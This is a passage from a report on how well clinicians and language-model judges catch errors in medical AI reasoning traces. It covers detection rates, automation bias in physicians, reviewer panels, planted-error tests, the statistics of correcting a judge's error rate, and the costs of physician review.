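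Mistakes in the reference probably explain less. If 10% of the 160 "flawed" answers were actually right, and the clinicians had correctly approved all of them, the detection rate would rise to only 49% (71 of 144). About half of the 160 reference labels would have to be wrong for the true rate to reach 90%. The researchers had already removed every question on which both of their own clinicians rejected the key. This should have removed many faulty keys and some of the hardest questions, which would make the clinicians look better.

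Clinicians did much better on single sentences about surgery. Three outside clinicians judged 168 sentences, and their majority vote caught 35 of the 39 flawed ones (90%) and passed 92% of the correct ones. Their descriptions of the flaws matched the known ones in 85% of cases. But the researchers had left out sentences on which their two original reviewers disagreed, so the remaining cases were relatively clear, and a vote of three can correct one person's mistake. The rate for an ordinary review of traces probably falls between the 44% and the 90%, because the first comes from a very hard task and the second from a fairly easy one.

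Flaws are also harder to find when the conclusion is right. Nobody has measured this in the medical part of *FindTheFlaws*, but the collection also includes arguments about whether computer code works. Human programmers gave the same account of the flaw as the reference in 60% of cases when the argument reached the wrong conclusion, but in only 26% when it reached the right one. The 26% partly reflects disagreement about what the flaw was, since usually only one of the two original programmers had noticed any. If clinicians behave similarly, they will miss a larger share of the errors in traces that end in correct answers.

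### Doctors using AI advice

*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026), a newsletter article by a physician, describes a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in September 2026. Junior clinicians read medical information from GPT-4o in simulated encounters and detected only 15.8% of the hallucinations. They did no better when the clinical stakes were higher, and 13% of them found no hallucinations at all. Chance could explain the 13%, even if none of the clinicians were unusually careless. If each clinician saw about a dozen hallucinations and had a 15.8% chance of catching each one, about 13% would find none.

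Ashoo also discusses a randomised trial, published in *NEJM AI* in April 2026, in which wrong advice made physicians less accurate. The preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gives the details. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. The trial involved 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI and judging its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations and other resources. One group got the unmodified recommendations, while the other got recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. According to the trial's registry entry, Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should have been able to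 identify them.

Three physicians who did not know the groups scored the results.

| Measure | Unmodified advice | Errors in 3 of 6 cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The widely quoted fall from 90% to 76% is in the accuracy of the first-choice diagnosis, a secondary measure. It understates the effect of bad advice because it averages over all six cases, and the advice contained errors in only three. If the physicians offered the flawed advice did as well as the other group on the three unaltered cases, their accuracy on the altered ones was about 62% ($2 \times 76.1 - 90.5$), a drop of almost 29 points. The effect was probably larger still among physicians who read the false advice, since NEJM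 Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT.

Physicians in the trial were still susceptible to automation bias after 20 hours of training in AI. Ashoo concludes from the trial that the training made no difference, but the trial can't establish this because it had no untrained group for comparison.

An organiser can't use these results to estimate how many errors reviewers will miss in an audit. The physicians in the trial had to diagnose patients, with an average of 12.5 minutes per case, and nobody had asked them to look for errors in the advice. An auditor's only job is to find errors, and an audit can use a second reviewer and allow time to look up every claim. But an auditor has only the text, and can't examine the patient or order another test as a doctor at the bedside can.

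A model's reasoning can still sway the clinicians who check it. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), 111 medical students diagnosed cases with misleading AI explanations, correct ones or none. Misleading explanations made the students significantly less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly improve their accuracy. Experienced clinicians may be less easily misled, but the result is a good reason to have reviewers write down their own answer before they read the model's reasoning.

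### What a panel catches

Adding reviewers can catch more errors, depending on how the organiser combines their labels. Suppose each reviewer catches 45% of errors, close to the rate on the hard MedQA answers, and their misses are independent. Two reviewers then both miss an error with probability $0.55^2$, or 30%, so flagging a step when either marks it catches 70% of errors. Requiring both to mark it catches only $0.45^2$, or 20%. If each reviewer also wrongly flags 8% of correct steps, the rules compare as follows.

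| A step counts as an error if it is marked by | Errors caught | Correct steps wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The only reviewer | 45% | 8% |
| Either of two | 70% | 15% |
| Both of two | 20% | 1% |
| Any of three | 83% | 22% |
| At least two of three | 43% | 2% |

A majority vote of three reviewers catches slightly fewer errors than a single reviewer does. Voting improves detection only if each reviewer is more likely than not to catch the error, as the surgical reviewers probably were. If each is more likely to miss it, the other two will usually outvote a reviewer who catches it. The advantage of voting here is that it produces few false flags.

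The rule also changes the reported error rate. If 200 of 1,000 steps contain errors, the true rate is 20%. One reviewer would flag about 154 steps, including 64 that are correct, for a reported rate of 15%. Counting a step when either of two reviewers flags it would give 26%, and requiring both would give 5%. The reported rate can therefore be far from the true rate even if every reviewer works conscientiously.

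### Shared blind spots

In practice, reviewers' misses are rarely independent, because some errors are obvious and others are hard for anyone with similar training to see. Suppose that each reviewer has an 80% chance of catching each error in the easier half and a 10% chance in the harder half. Each reviewer catches 45% of errors overall, and at least one of two reviewers catches 58%, compared with 70% if their misses were independent. A third reviewer adds 6 points instead of 14, because the remaining errors are mostly the hard ones.

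A model's argument can lead reviewers to miss its errors. The regular reviewer of the hard MedQA questions chose the same answer as GPT-4 on about 201 of the 319, although the model matched the answer key on only 64. This reviewer must therefore have shared the model's wrong answer on at least 137 questions, or about 90% of the reviewer's 153 disagreements with the key. For the second reviewers, the share was at least 73%. If the reviewers had picked among the four wrong options at random, only about a quarter of their wrong answers would have matched the model's. Some answers in the key may be wrong, and some wrong options are tempting to people and models alike. But the model's argument seems likely to have persuaded both reviewers on some questions, and in those cases the second review gave little protection against error.

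The organiser can choose reviewers with different training so that they are less likely to miss the same errors. Liu and colleagues' two fertility specialists worked in separate clinical teams but were on the faculty of the same academic medical centre, so they may have shared some local habits. For a treatment decision, a pharmacist might notice a drug interaction that two physicians from the same department would miss, so adding a pharmacist may help more than adding three more physicians with similar training.

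### Measuring detection with planted errors

An organiser can measure what a panel misses by planting known errors among the real traces. This takes several steps:

1. Choose traces that clinicians have already checked carefully and found sound.
2. Change some of them, for example by altering a dose, reversing the order of two events or deleting a necessary warning. Record where each error is and why it is wrong.
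3. Have a clinician outside the panel confirm that each change really is an error.
4. Mix the altered traces with the others, and tell all the reviewers that the set may contain planted errors, but not how many or where.
5. Count how many planted errors each reviewer finds and explains correctly, and how many each rule for combining their labels would catch.

Planted errors need to resemble the ones models make. If they are too obvious, the panel will seem better at catching errors than it is. Recchia and colleagues found such errors laborious to write in other subjects. A model drafted flawed solutions to 198 difficult science questions, and experts had to modify 165 of them, mainly to make the errors more subtle. In mathematics and related subjects, the researchers started with 187 solutions and kept 95 usable pairs. They dropped the rest because of mistakes in the original data, explanations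 too thin to verify or planted errors that didn't make sense.

The set of planted errors should include omissions and flaws in reasoning traces with correct answers, which reviewers are especially likely to miss. *Integrating AI into clinical education* (2025), a study of 142 trainees in general practice, sorted hallucinations into right answers with flawed explanations, wrong answers with explanations that contradict the facts, and wrong answers with correct explanations. An organiser can use these categories to see which kinds of error a panel tends to miss. Planted errors should also be few compared with sound steps, because reviewers behave differently when errors are common.

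If a panel of clinicians detects about 45% of 100 planted errors, the margin of error is about plus or minus 10 percentage points. With 40 planted errors, it is about 15 points. A small set may be enough to identify a very poor panel, but not to distinguish a fair panel from a good one.

The organiser can then use the results to correct the reported error rate. If $a$ is the share of steps that the panel flags, $d$ its detection rate and $f$ the share of correct steps it wrongly flags, the true rate is approximately

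$\dfrac{a - f}{d - f}$.

For the single reviewer who flagged 15.4% of steps, this gives $(0.154 - 0.08) / (0.45 - 0.08)$, or 20%, which is the true rate in that example. The organiser estimates $f$ from the unaltered steps in the checked traces. The correction works only if planted errors are about as hard to find as real ones. If they are easier, $d$ will be too high and the corrected rate too low. The organiser must also leave the altered traces out of the model's score and label them in any published data so nobody mistakes them for the model's own work.

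### When the model knows more than the reviewer

Judging by exam scores, some models now have more medical knowledge than many of the clinicians who review them. On the hard MedQA questions, OpenAI's o3-mini, a small model from January 2025, recognised 78% of GPT-4's flawed answers and all 62 correct ones. The outside clinicians recognised 44% of the flawed answers and 92% of the correct ones. People disagree about how useful a clinician's verdict is in this situation.

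A clinician checking a model's reasoning may reject a true statement because it is unfamiliar, or approve a false one because it sounds right. Some evidence suggests that such checks can do harm. Medical Economics describes research in which AI alone outperformed humans on some tasks, and adding a person to check its work made the results significantly worse. It also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than medical AI alone. One reason Medical Economics gives is that people, especially highly trained experts, tend to override a computer's advice even when they know the computer is more accurate.

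Defenders of clinician review can reply that a reviewer doesn't need to know more than the model to show that a step is wrong. A model may know far more about rare diseases and still write that a patient has HIV when the record shows otherwise, an error any careful clinician can catch by reading the record. A reviewer can also open the guideline that a trace cites and see whether it supports the claim. This can be well worth doing, as Ashoo cites a 2026 study of GPT-5 and two older models in which the rate of evidence support was only 60% to 65%. The studies of human-AI teams mostly concern who makes the better decision, not whether a clinician can prove a written statement false.

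Both sides are partly right, because some things are much easier to check than others. Ashoo divides the work into three checks: whether the sources exist and contain what the model claims, whether the model has interpreted them properly, and whether the conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits the patient. He considers the first straightforward, the second slow, and the third more than most doctors have time for. A model that knows more than the reviewer has the biggest advantage in the third check, where a recommendation can be wrong even if every citation is genuine.

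A verdict is therefore most useful when the reviewer backs it with evidence that someone else can inspect. If the reviewer objects that the patient is listed as HIV-negative in their record, anyone can confirm it, whether or not the reviewer is better at medicine than the model. "I would not have chosen this drug" is weak evidence against a model that usually chooses better than the reviewer, and the organiser should record it as a disagreement until someone finds evidence either way. An approval is harder to back up, because it rests on the reviewer having found nothing wrong. The organiser should report it as "no error found", along with the share of planted errors of the same kind that the panel caught.

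## Using language models to do part of the review

Clinicians work slowly and miss errors, so many researchers have a judge model do some of the labelling. A judge can apply the same instructions to thousands of reasoning steps, but its labels are much more reliable for some tasks than for others.

### Four jobs for a judge model

The easiest job for a language model is to compare a trace with steps that experts have already written, because it only has to recognise the experts' reasoning in the trace. For MedThink-Bench, Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the question, the trace and one expert step at a time, and had it decide whether the trace supported that step. One question concerns a man who develops pneumonia a week after going into hospital with a stroke. The experts listed three steps: his fever and blood count suggest a bacterial infection, the timing suggests that he caught it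 in hospital, and the usual cause in such patients is *Staphylococcus aureus*. The trace from Llama 3.3 70B named a different bacterium as the cause and scored 2 out of 3.

A judge that labels isolated steps without such a list has to rely on its own medical knowledge. Kimi-K2.6 did this in the distillation audit by Jiang and colleagues. It had the answer key, but that is rarely enough to determine whether a claim about a mechanism is true.

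A judge can also flag suspect steps for a clinician to check. *EVIGEN* (Li, Burre and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts outcomes such as an ADHD diagnosis from years of a child's health records, then writes out its reasons with quotations. A program checks that each quotation appears in the record. A small verifier model then estimates the probability that each step is correct, and flags doubtful steps with a likely type of error. This could save a lot of reading, since the ADHD records average about 108,000 tokens (word fragments) per patient. But Li and colleagues trained the verifier on errors they had GPT-4o-mini insert, and it may be worse at catching the errors that models make by accident.

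Finally, a judge model can replace the clinician. The distillation audit came close, because Kimi-K2.6 labelled more than 36,000 steps and the two clinical experts labelled 450.

### A prompt that ignores tone

Kimi-K2.6 received the question, its four options, the correct answer and a single step. In shortened and reworded form, its instructions were:

> Act as a senior physician checking one step of a medical AI's reasoning. Decide only whether the step says something medically false. Disregard its tone, grammar and how confident it sounds, including the difference between "is" and "may be". Reply "correct", "error" or "uncertain", and explain why in one sentence.

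The full prompt also has four worked examples. The one-sentence explanations are worth requesting even if nobody plans to read them all, because a clinician can use them later to check whether the judge had a good reason to flag a step.

Jiang and colleagues tested the effect of these instructions with another judge, GLM-4-32B. With a plainer prompt, the measured error rate was 14.3 percentage points higher for the trained model than for the original. With the prompt above, the gap was 7.7 points. Nearly half of the apparent decline in reasoning may therefore have come from the trained model's more confident wording. But the plainer prompt also lacked the worked examples, so wording may not explain all of the change in the gap.

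### How judges compare with clinicians

Language models acting as judges agree most closely with clinicians when they are given reasoning steps written by clinicians. In MedThink-Bench, the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts' was 0.68 to 0.87 with these steps, depending on which model's reasoning was being scored. Without them, it was 0.01 to 0.27.

Liu and colleagues, who traced MedQA questions to their sources, report a better result for a judge without expert steps. They had GPT-5-mini find false statements in a small model's traces and rate their severity. A physician checked 100 of these statements and agreed that 96 were false. The other four were borderline, and the judge had treated them too strictly. The physician's severity ratings had a correlation of 0.86 with the judge's.

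This 96% is the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are right. It doesn't show how many false statements the judge missed. If the traces contained 120 false statements and the judge correctly flagged 96, it would have caught 80% of them. If they contained 960, it would have caught 10%, with the same precision. To find out how many the judge missed, a clinician has to read statements that it passed. Until someone does, the judge's count of 2.6 false statements per MedQA trace is better read as a rough minimum.

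*Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Kohli, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured what judges miss. A small model recommended the next step for 40 real patients in paediatric urology, and two physicians labelled the 305 steps of its reasoning. The published rates imply that the physicians found fault with 145 steps. Several judges then labelled the same steps without any reference.

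| Judge | Problematic steps caught | Sound steps passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 15% | 98% |
| Qwen3-30B | 4% | 96% |

The judge that caught the most problematic steps still missed more than half of them. If a clinician had read only the steps that GPT-5.4-mini flagged, the workload would have fallen from 305 steps to about 92, but 82 of the 213 unread steps (38%) would have been problematic. The standard was strict because it counted hedged and partly true steps as problematic. A judge prompted to ignore hedging would pass some of these by design.

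Kohli and colleagues propose a different method. A model judges only whether earlier steps support a later one, and a fixed algorithm then traces each step back to the facts of the case. The method caught 51% to 64% of problematic steps but also flagged 41% to 48% of sound ones. They rank its best version above every direct judge because their main score rewards a balance between the two rates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 may be more useful to a reviewer with limited time, since it wrongly flagged only 10% of sound steps.

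Omissions are even harder for language models to detect. The judges that DeLucia and colleagues tested on chatbots' answers often matched the clinicians' verdicts but gave different reasons, and their verdicts were hardly better than guesses. On the dataset where clinicians had marked omissions directly, the judges' AUC was 0.49 to 0.56. AUC is the chance that a judge scores a random complete answer above a random incomplete one, so guessing would give 0.5. One version of GPT-5 Mini flagged every incomplete answer, but it must have flagged nearly all the complete ones too, because only 34% of its flags were right, the same as the share of incomplete answers in the dataset.

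In both of the study's datasets, clinicians who wanted to catch 90% of the incomplete answers would still have had to read at least 90% of all answers. When the judges missed an incomplete answer, they usually had not identified the clinician's concern. They wrongly flagged complete answers mostly over details that the clinician considered inessential.

### How judges compare with one another

An error rate can depend more on the judge than on the model under review. Jiang and colleagues had three judges label traces from the teacher and from the small model before and after its training. They also trained a second copy of the small model on traces from a weaker teacher.

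| Judge | Teacher | Small model before training | After training on the teacher's traces | After training on a weaker teacher's traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 17.3% | 30.6% | 50.3% | 41.1% |
| GLM-4-32B | 6.9% | 9.7% | 17.3% | 15.6% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 12.7% | 18.2% | 26.0% | 26.4% |

Kimi-K2.6 labelled more questions than the others, but that can't account for a threefold difference. GLM-4-32B and Hunyuan-A13B also answered "uncertain" on more than half of the steps. On the steps both judged, their kappa was 0.43, compared with 0.56 for the two clinical experts on their own sample. The two judges agreed better on steps that raised or eliminated a diagnosis (about 0.52) than on plain factual claims (0.34). Clinicians, who can look facts up, tend to agree better on the factual claims.

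All three judges nevertheless found more errors after training than before. There is a simple reason why comparisons hold up better than absolute rates. Let sensitivity be the share of real errors that a judge flags, and specificity the share of sound steps that it passes. If both are the same for models A and B, then

$\text{observed gap} = (\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1) \times \text{true gap}$.

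The factor in brackets is at most 1 and is positive for any judge that does better than chance. A mediocre judge therefore shrinks the measured gap between two models but still tends to rank them in the right order.

This holds only if the judge treats both models alike, and the audit gives some reason to doubt that it does. On the kinds of steps that the experts labelled, Kimi-K2.6 found a gap of 17 points between the trained and original models, while the experts found 13. By the formula, the judge's gap should have been smaller than the experts'. Kimi-K2.6 may have been stricter with the trained model, or the experts may have missed more of its errors. With only 150 expert-labelled steps per model, the discrepancy could also be due to chance.

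Language-model judges are less reliable when the differences are small. The judge Kimi-K2.6 found far fewer errors after a model was trained on the weaker teacher's traces than after training on the stronger teacher's, but the judge Hunyuan-A13B found slightly more. An organiser who used only one judge would not have known the comparison was in doubt.

Scores also depend on the judge's ability. When Zhou and colleagues had ten judges score the same traces against the expert steps, the seven larger models gave average scores of 52% to 55%. The three small Llama models gave 70% to 89%, presumably because they credited the traces with steps that weren't there. Rewording the prompt made much less difference, with five versions giving 54% to 57%.

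### Correcting a judge with clinicians' labels

If clinicians label a subset of the steps, the organiser can estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity and use them to correct its error rate. The judge flags some steps that contain errors and some that don't, so

$\text{observed rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true rate} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{true rate})$.

Solving for the true rate gives

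$\text{true rate} = \dfrac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this estimator to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. The estimator applies the same correction used for a panel tested with planted errors, except that the detection rates come from clinicians' labels.

Suppose a judge flags 20% of steps, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.85. The estimate is

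$\dfrac{0.20 + 0.85 - 1}{0.80 + 0.85 - 1} = \dfrac{0.05}{0.65} = 7.7\%$.

At that rate, 1,000 steps contain 77 errors. The judge catches about 62 of them and wrongly flags about 138 of the 923 sound steps. More than two thirds of its roughly 200 flags are false alarms, even though it classifies most steps correctly.

The estimate depends heavily on the specificity. If the specificity were 0.80 instead of 0.85, the corrected rate would be zero, and if it were 0.90, the rate would be 14.3%. Changing the sensitivity to 0.70 or 0.90 has a much smaller effect, giving rates of 9.1% and 6.7%.

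The organiser has to include this uncertainty in the result. Suppose the judge labels 2,000 steps, and clinicians label a separate set, finding 100 steps with errors and 200 sound ones. If the steps are independent, the margin of error is about 1.8 points for the judge's 20% but about 7.6 points for the corrected 7.7%, so the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to 15%. Raising the number of sound steps to 1,000 would reduce the margin to about 4 points. More steps with errors would barely help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from estimating the judge's specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a way to divide the clinicians' labels between the two groups to make the confidence interval as short as possible.

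The correction rests on several assumptions:

- The clinicians' labels are right. If the clinicians miss errors that the judge catches, the judge's specificity will look too low.
- The clinicians label steps that the judge passed as well as steps that it flagged. Otherwise nobody can estimate the sensitivity.
- The labelled subset is independent of the steps whose rate the organiser wants to correct.
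- The judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both sets. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one calibration for several models depends on this.

The same paper warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. In the urology study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a sensitivity of 0.41 and a specificity of 0.90, so the denominator is 0.31, and a one-point error in the observed rate becomes an error of more than three points in the corrected rate. Qwen3-30B flagged about 4% of problematic steps and about 4% of sound ones, so its denominator is roughly zero and no formula can recover an error rate from its labels.

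When clinicians can label steps from the model under review, the organiser can instead use the simpler weighting method for enriched samples. This method doesn't assume that the judge behaves the same on other models, but it requires clinicians to label steps from each new model.

### How much to delegate

The strongest argument for delegating review to models is that they can match or beat clinicians at finding flaws. Recchia and colleagues gave several models from 2024 and early 2025 the same tasks as their outside clinicians. The clinicians worked alone on the hard MedQA questions and voted in groups of three on the surgical sentences.

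| | MedQA answers judged correctly | MedQA flaws named correctly | Surgical sentences judged correctly | Surgical flaws named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 58% | 34% | 91% | 85% |
| o3-mini | 84% | 66% | 91% | 82% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83% | 54% | 87% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 30% | 89% | 75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45% | 5% | 80% | 45% |

On the surgical sentences, o3-mini did about as well as three clinicians together. On the MedQA answers, it identified the same flaw as the reference clinician almost twice as often as another clinician did.

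The urology results are less encouraging, even though those judges are newer. One likely reason is that a model can't check a real case the way it can check an exam question, which has a single best option. A strong model can solve the exam question itself and reject any answer that reaches a different option. Most of the commercial judges in the urology study were also smaller, cheaper versions, so the strongest current models may do better.

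Models have also shown no advantage over people on the errors that people find hardest. When the flawed arguments about computer code reached the right conclusion, o3-mini named the flaw 24% of the time, about as often as the human programmers did. If medicine is similar, using a model as the judge won't solve the problem of right answers with faulty reasoning.

One argument against having a model do part of the review is that models tend to make the same mistakes, so the judge may miss errors in the reasoning it checks. Using a judge from another company probably helps only partly. The best protection is to have clinicians label steps the judge didn't flag, because they can find errors that every model misses.

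References can also be circular when a language model helps produce them. DeLucia and colleagues included HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with checklists written by clinicians. They used GPT-4.1 to decide which answers met the checklists, and treated its verdicts as the clinicians' view. Judges that used the same checklists reached an AUC of 0.85 to 0.93, far above their results on the other datasets. DeLucia and colleagues recognised the circularity and excluded these results. Recchia and colleagues' scores for naming flaws have a milder version of the problem, because a Claude model decided whether each explanation matched the clinician's, and Claude models were among those tested. Readers should check whether the reference labels came from people before trusting a judge's high score.

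Seeing the judge's labels may also lead clinicians to skim steps it has passed or accept its flags without looking anything up. In the automation-bias trial, doctors became less accurate when they had flawed AI advice, and flawed flags would probably affect reviewers too. Jiang and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the judge's labels from their experts.

An organiser can hide the judge's flags on a random share of the traces, since hiding all of them would lose the reading time the system is meant to save. The organiser can then compare how many errors clinicians find in steps the judge did not flag, with and without the flags visible. If clinicians find fewer when they can see the flags, the flags are making them careless. The traces with hidden flags also provide independent labels for correcting the judge's error rate.

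## What review costs and where to spend physician hours

A judge model can label thousands of steps for a few dollars, so nearly all the cost of a review is the clinicians' time. An organiser can estimate that time by multiplying the number of items by the readings per item and the minutes per reading. The minutes per reading are the hardest to guess because they vary about thirtyfold between published projects.

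### Hourly rates and reading times

Family physicians employed in the United States earned an average of $123 an hour in May 2025, and general internists earned $128, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). These figures exclude benefits and self-employed doctors, so contractors will probably charge somewhat more. *Medical Expert*, a job listing from Mercor, which recruits specialists for AI developers, offers $130 to $150 an hour to physicians with at least two years of US practice, plus a possible bonus of $30 an hour. A rate of $140 an hour is therefore reasonable for a US budget.

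The table below applies that rate to several kinds of work. *BanTMedQA* (2026) is a set of medical questions in Bangla, and *JHealthBench-L* (2026) adapts a set of health conversations for Japan. In *MedPAIR* (2025), medical trainees marked how relevant each sentence of an exam question was to the answer. *Decide less, communicate more* (2025) is a study of medical fact-checking. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), clinicians wrote scoring rubrics for notes that an AI system drafts from recorded consultations.

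| Work | Minutes per item | Cost at $140 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Rate an answer (*BanTMedQA*) | About 1 | $2 |
| Mark the relevant sentences in a question (*MedPAIR*) | 3.3 | $8 |
| Check a MedQA answer key | 4.3 | $10 |
| Review an adapted case (*JHealthBench-L*) | 15 (planned) | $35 |
| Write a rubric that passes a validation test (Shah and colleagues) | 17.7 | $41 |
| Fact-check a medical claim (*Decide less, communicate more*) | About 20 | $47 |
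| Answer a hard question and critique a model's reasoning (Recchia and colleagues) | 29 (median) | $68 |

The 18 physicians who checked MedQA's answer key for the Med-Gemini project took an average of 255 seconds per question. At that rate, three ratings on each of 1,273 questions take about 270 hours and cost $38,000. Two clinicians who each spend 29 minutes on every one of Recchia and colleagues' 319 questions need roughly 310 hours, which costs $43,000. The two projects would cost about the same, but the first covers four times as many questions because its physicians didn't have to read any reasoning.

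The second total is probably too low because it multiplies the clinicians' self-reported median time, and a few very slow questions can raise the average well above the median. In *MedPAIR*, for example, the standard deviation was 3.4 minutes, slightly more than the average. A budget should use the average time from a pilot.

Physicians in other countries often cost much less. *JHealthBench-L* paid about 860,000 yen for about 80 planned hours, or nearly 11,000 yen an hour. *BanTMedQA* paid about 300 taka (under $3) an hour for rating answers. That rate isn't necessarily exploitative, since the physicians' average pay across all their work was 4% to 30% higher than that of a newly hired government doctor in Bangladesh. But hiring abroad saves money on questions about American practice only if the reviewers know American practice.

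How an organiser pays reviewers also affects how carefully they read. *ProMedical* (2026) paid physicians with at least five years' experience $4 per item, a rate meant to encourage careful reasoning. At that rate, a physician would have to finish each item in 1.7 minutes to earn $140 an hour. Hourly pay removes this incentive to rush. If the organiser has to pay per item, the price should be based on how long an item takes a reviewer who looks things up.

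Recruitment also takes time, although the price rarely includes it. For *Decide less, communicate more*, the researchers spent four weeks finding five medical experts. They received 117 proposals, gave 19 candidates a trial task and shortlisted seven for interviews. The annotation cost only $1,432, which paid for between 41 and 65 hours at $22 to $35 an hour.

### Work that can be used again

Physician hours are more useful when they produce something the organiser can reuse, such as a scoring rubric. In Shah and colleagues' study, clinicians compared three to five AI-written notes on the same consultation, picked the best and the worst, and then wrote a rubric listing what a good note should contain, with a weight for each item. A rubric passed only if a model that used it to score each note three times always scored the clinician's best note above the worst.

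The 20 clinicians spent 919 hours on this, or 34 minutes for each of the 1,646 rubrics in the final set. An accepted rubric cost an estimated $29.50, assuming $100 an hour, compared with $0.02 for one written by a language model. But the scoring model then applied these rubrics to ten notes per case from each of seven versions of the system. That makes about 115,000 combinations of note and rubric, with under half a minute of clinician time for each.

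For the later versions of the system, the cheap rubrics written by a model agreed with clinicians' rubrics about as well as clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other. Shah and colleagues compared how different rubrics ranked the same notes, using a measure on which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Two clinicians' rubrics scored 0.38 to 0.43 against each other, and a clinician's and a model's scored 0.42 to 0.46. However, matching the clinicians is a low standard because their own rubrics agreed so little, partly because most of these notes scored near the top of the scale.

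A review of reasoning can produce corrected answer keys and lists of the decisions each case requires, both of which can be reused. A clinician's labels on one model's trace are useful mainly for judging that model, while a corrected key makes scores more accurate for every model tested with it. This is a good reason to pay clinicians to check answer keys even when the review is about reasoning.

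### 311,088 items in two months

Very large reviews leave little time for each item. In a two-month project, the 160 physicians who worked on *SafeMed-R1* reviewed 362,130 questions with answers and written reasoning, and kept 311,088 of them. At least two licensed clinicians approved each item they kept. That makes at least 622,176 approvals, or about 3,900 per physician if they shared the work equally, not counting rejected items or time spent rewriting.

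A physician reviewing for ten hours a week alongside a clinical job would have had about 80 seconds per approval, and one reviewing full time would have had just over five minutes. At the pace of the MedQA key check, which involved no reasoning traces, each physician would have needed 32 hours a week. At 29 minutes per item, each would have needed about 1,880 hours in total, most of a working year.

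In 80 seconds a doctor can notice a wrong option or a muddled explanation, but can't look up a dose and also check every step against the case. The physicians left 81% of the items unedited, and only 0.44% of the items with complete scores got a zero for medical accuracy. Either good material or hurried reading would produce figures like these, so the published results don't show how closely the physicians read. A few hundred planted errors would have helped to show how many mistakes they missed.

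The quality control was also fairly loose for a dataset that others might treat as verified. Supervisors accepted a batch if at least 95% of the items they sampled met the standard. If every batch only just passed, about 15,500 of the final items would be defective.

Even the reasoning scores are hard to interpret. *SafeMed-R1* describes a scale from 0 to 2 and treats reasoning structure as a weakness because 94% of items scored only 1. But the reviewers' written standard defines only scores of 0 and 1 for structure, so a 1 may have been full marks.

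The project sensibly used another model, DeepSeek-R1, to decide which questions its experts should examine more closely. DeepSeek-R1 answered each question up to five times. If it failed all five times, as it did for 6.4% of items, at least two clinicians on an expert panel took a closer look at the question. This method can't catch a wrong answer that DeepSeek-R1 also gives.

### How 50 physician reviews helped correct a test

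Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) relied much more heavily on triage in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*. They examined MedCalc-Bench, which tests models on calculating medical scores from patients' notes. One of these scores, LACE, is used to estimate the risk that a patient will soon return to hospital. A man who stays for four days after an emergency admission, has diabetes and has visited the emergency department twice in recent months would score 11: 4 points for the length of his stay, 3 for the emergency admission, 2 for diabetes and 2 for the visits.

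A mistake about any of these facts changes the answer. MedCalc-Bench extracted the facts with GPT-4 and calculated the answers with scripts, and both steps sometimes went wrong. In one case GPT-4 seems to have recorded a haemoglobin value as albumin, a different blood protein. One script counted part of a coma score twice.

Ye and colleagues checked the 1,047 test questions in three phases:

1. **Automated audit.** Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, examined each recorded answer and the way GPT-4 and the scripts had produced it. The researchers ran this five times and flagged an answer if at least four runs found a clinically significant error. This flagged 279 answers (26.6%). A physician read seven of the flags in his own field and agreed with all of them.
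2. **Independent recomputation.** Five copies of the same model got only the patient's note and the question. They could search the web, run code or reply that the note lacked the necessary information. The researchers accepted a new label if four of the five agreed, or if three agreed and another came very close. This gave new labels to 887 questions and left 160 undecided. On 220 of the 887, the new label differed from the old one by more than 5%, and on another 66 the models found the question unanswerable.
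3. **Physician review.** The researchers ranked the questions by how far the old and new labels disagreed, and sampled 50 from the list. Three physicians divided these by specialty and worked out the scores without seeing either label. Each question got one physician.

The 286 disputed labels make up 27.3% of the test, and Ye and colleagues conclude that at least 27% of the labels are likely to be wrong or impossible to compute. On the 50 reviewed questions, the physicians' answers matched the new label 37 times (74%) and the old one 10 times (20%).

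The order of the phases saved money because each phase gave the researchers a reason to pay for the next. Hiding the old label in the second phase kept it from influencing the models.

But the new labels were wrong on 13 of the 50 questions, even though at least four copies of the model agreed on almost all of them. The researchers acknowledge that voting removes random errors but not mistakes that every copy makes.

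### Training on the corrected labels

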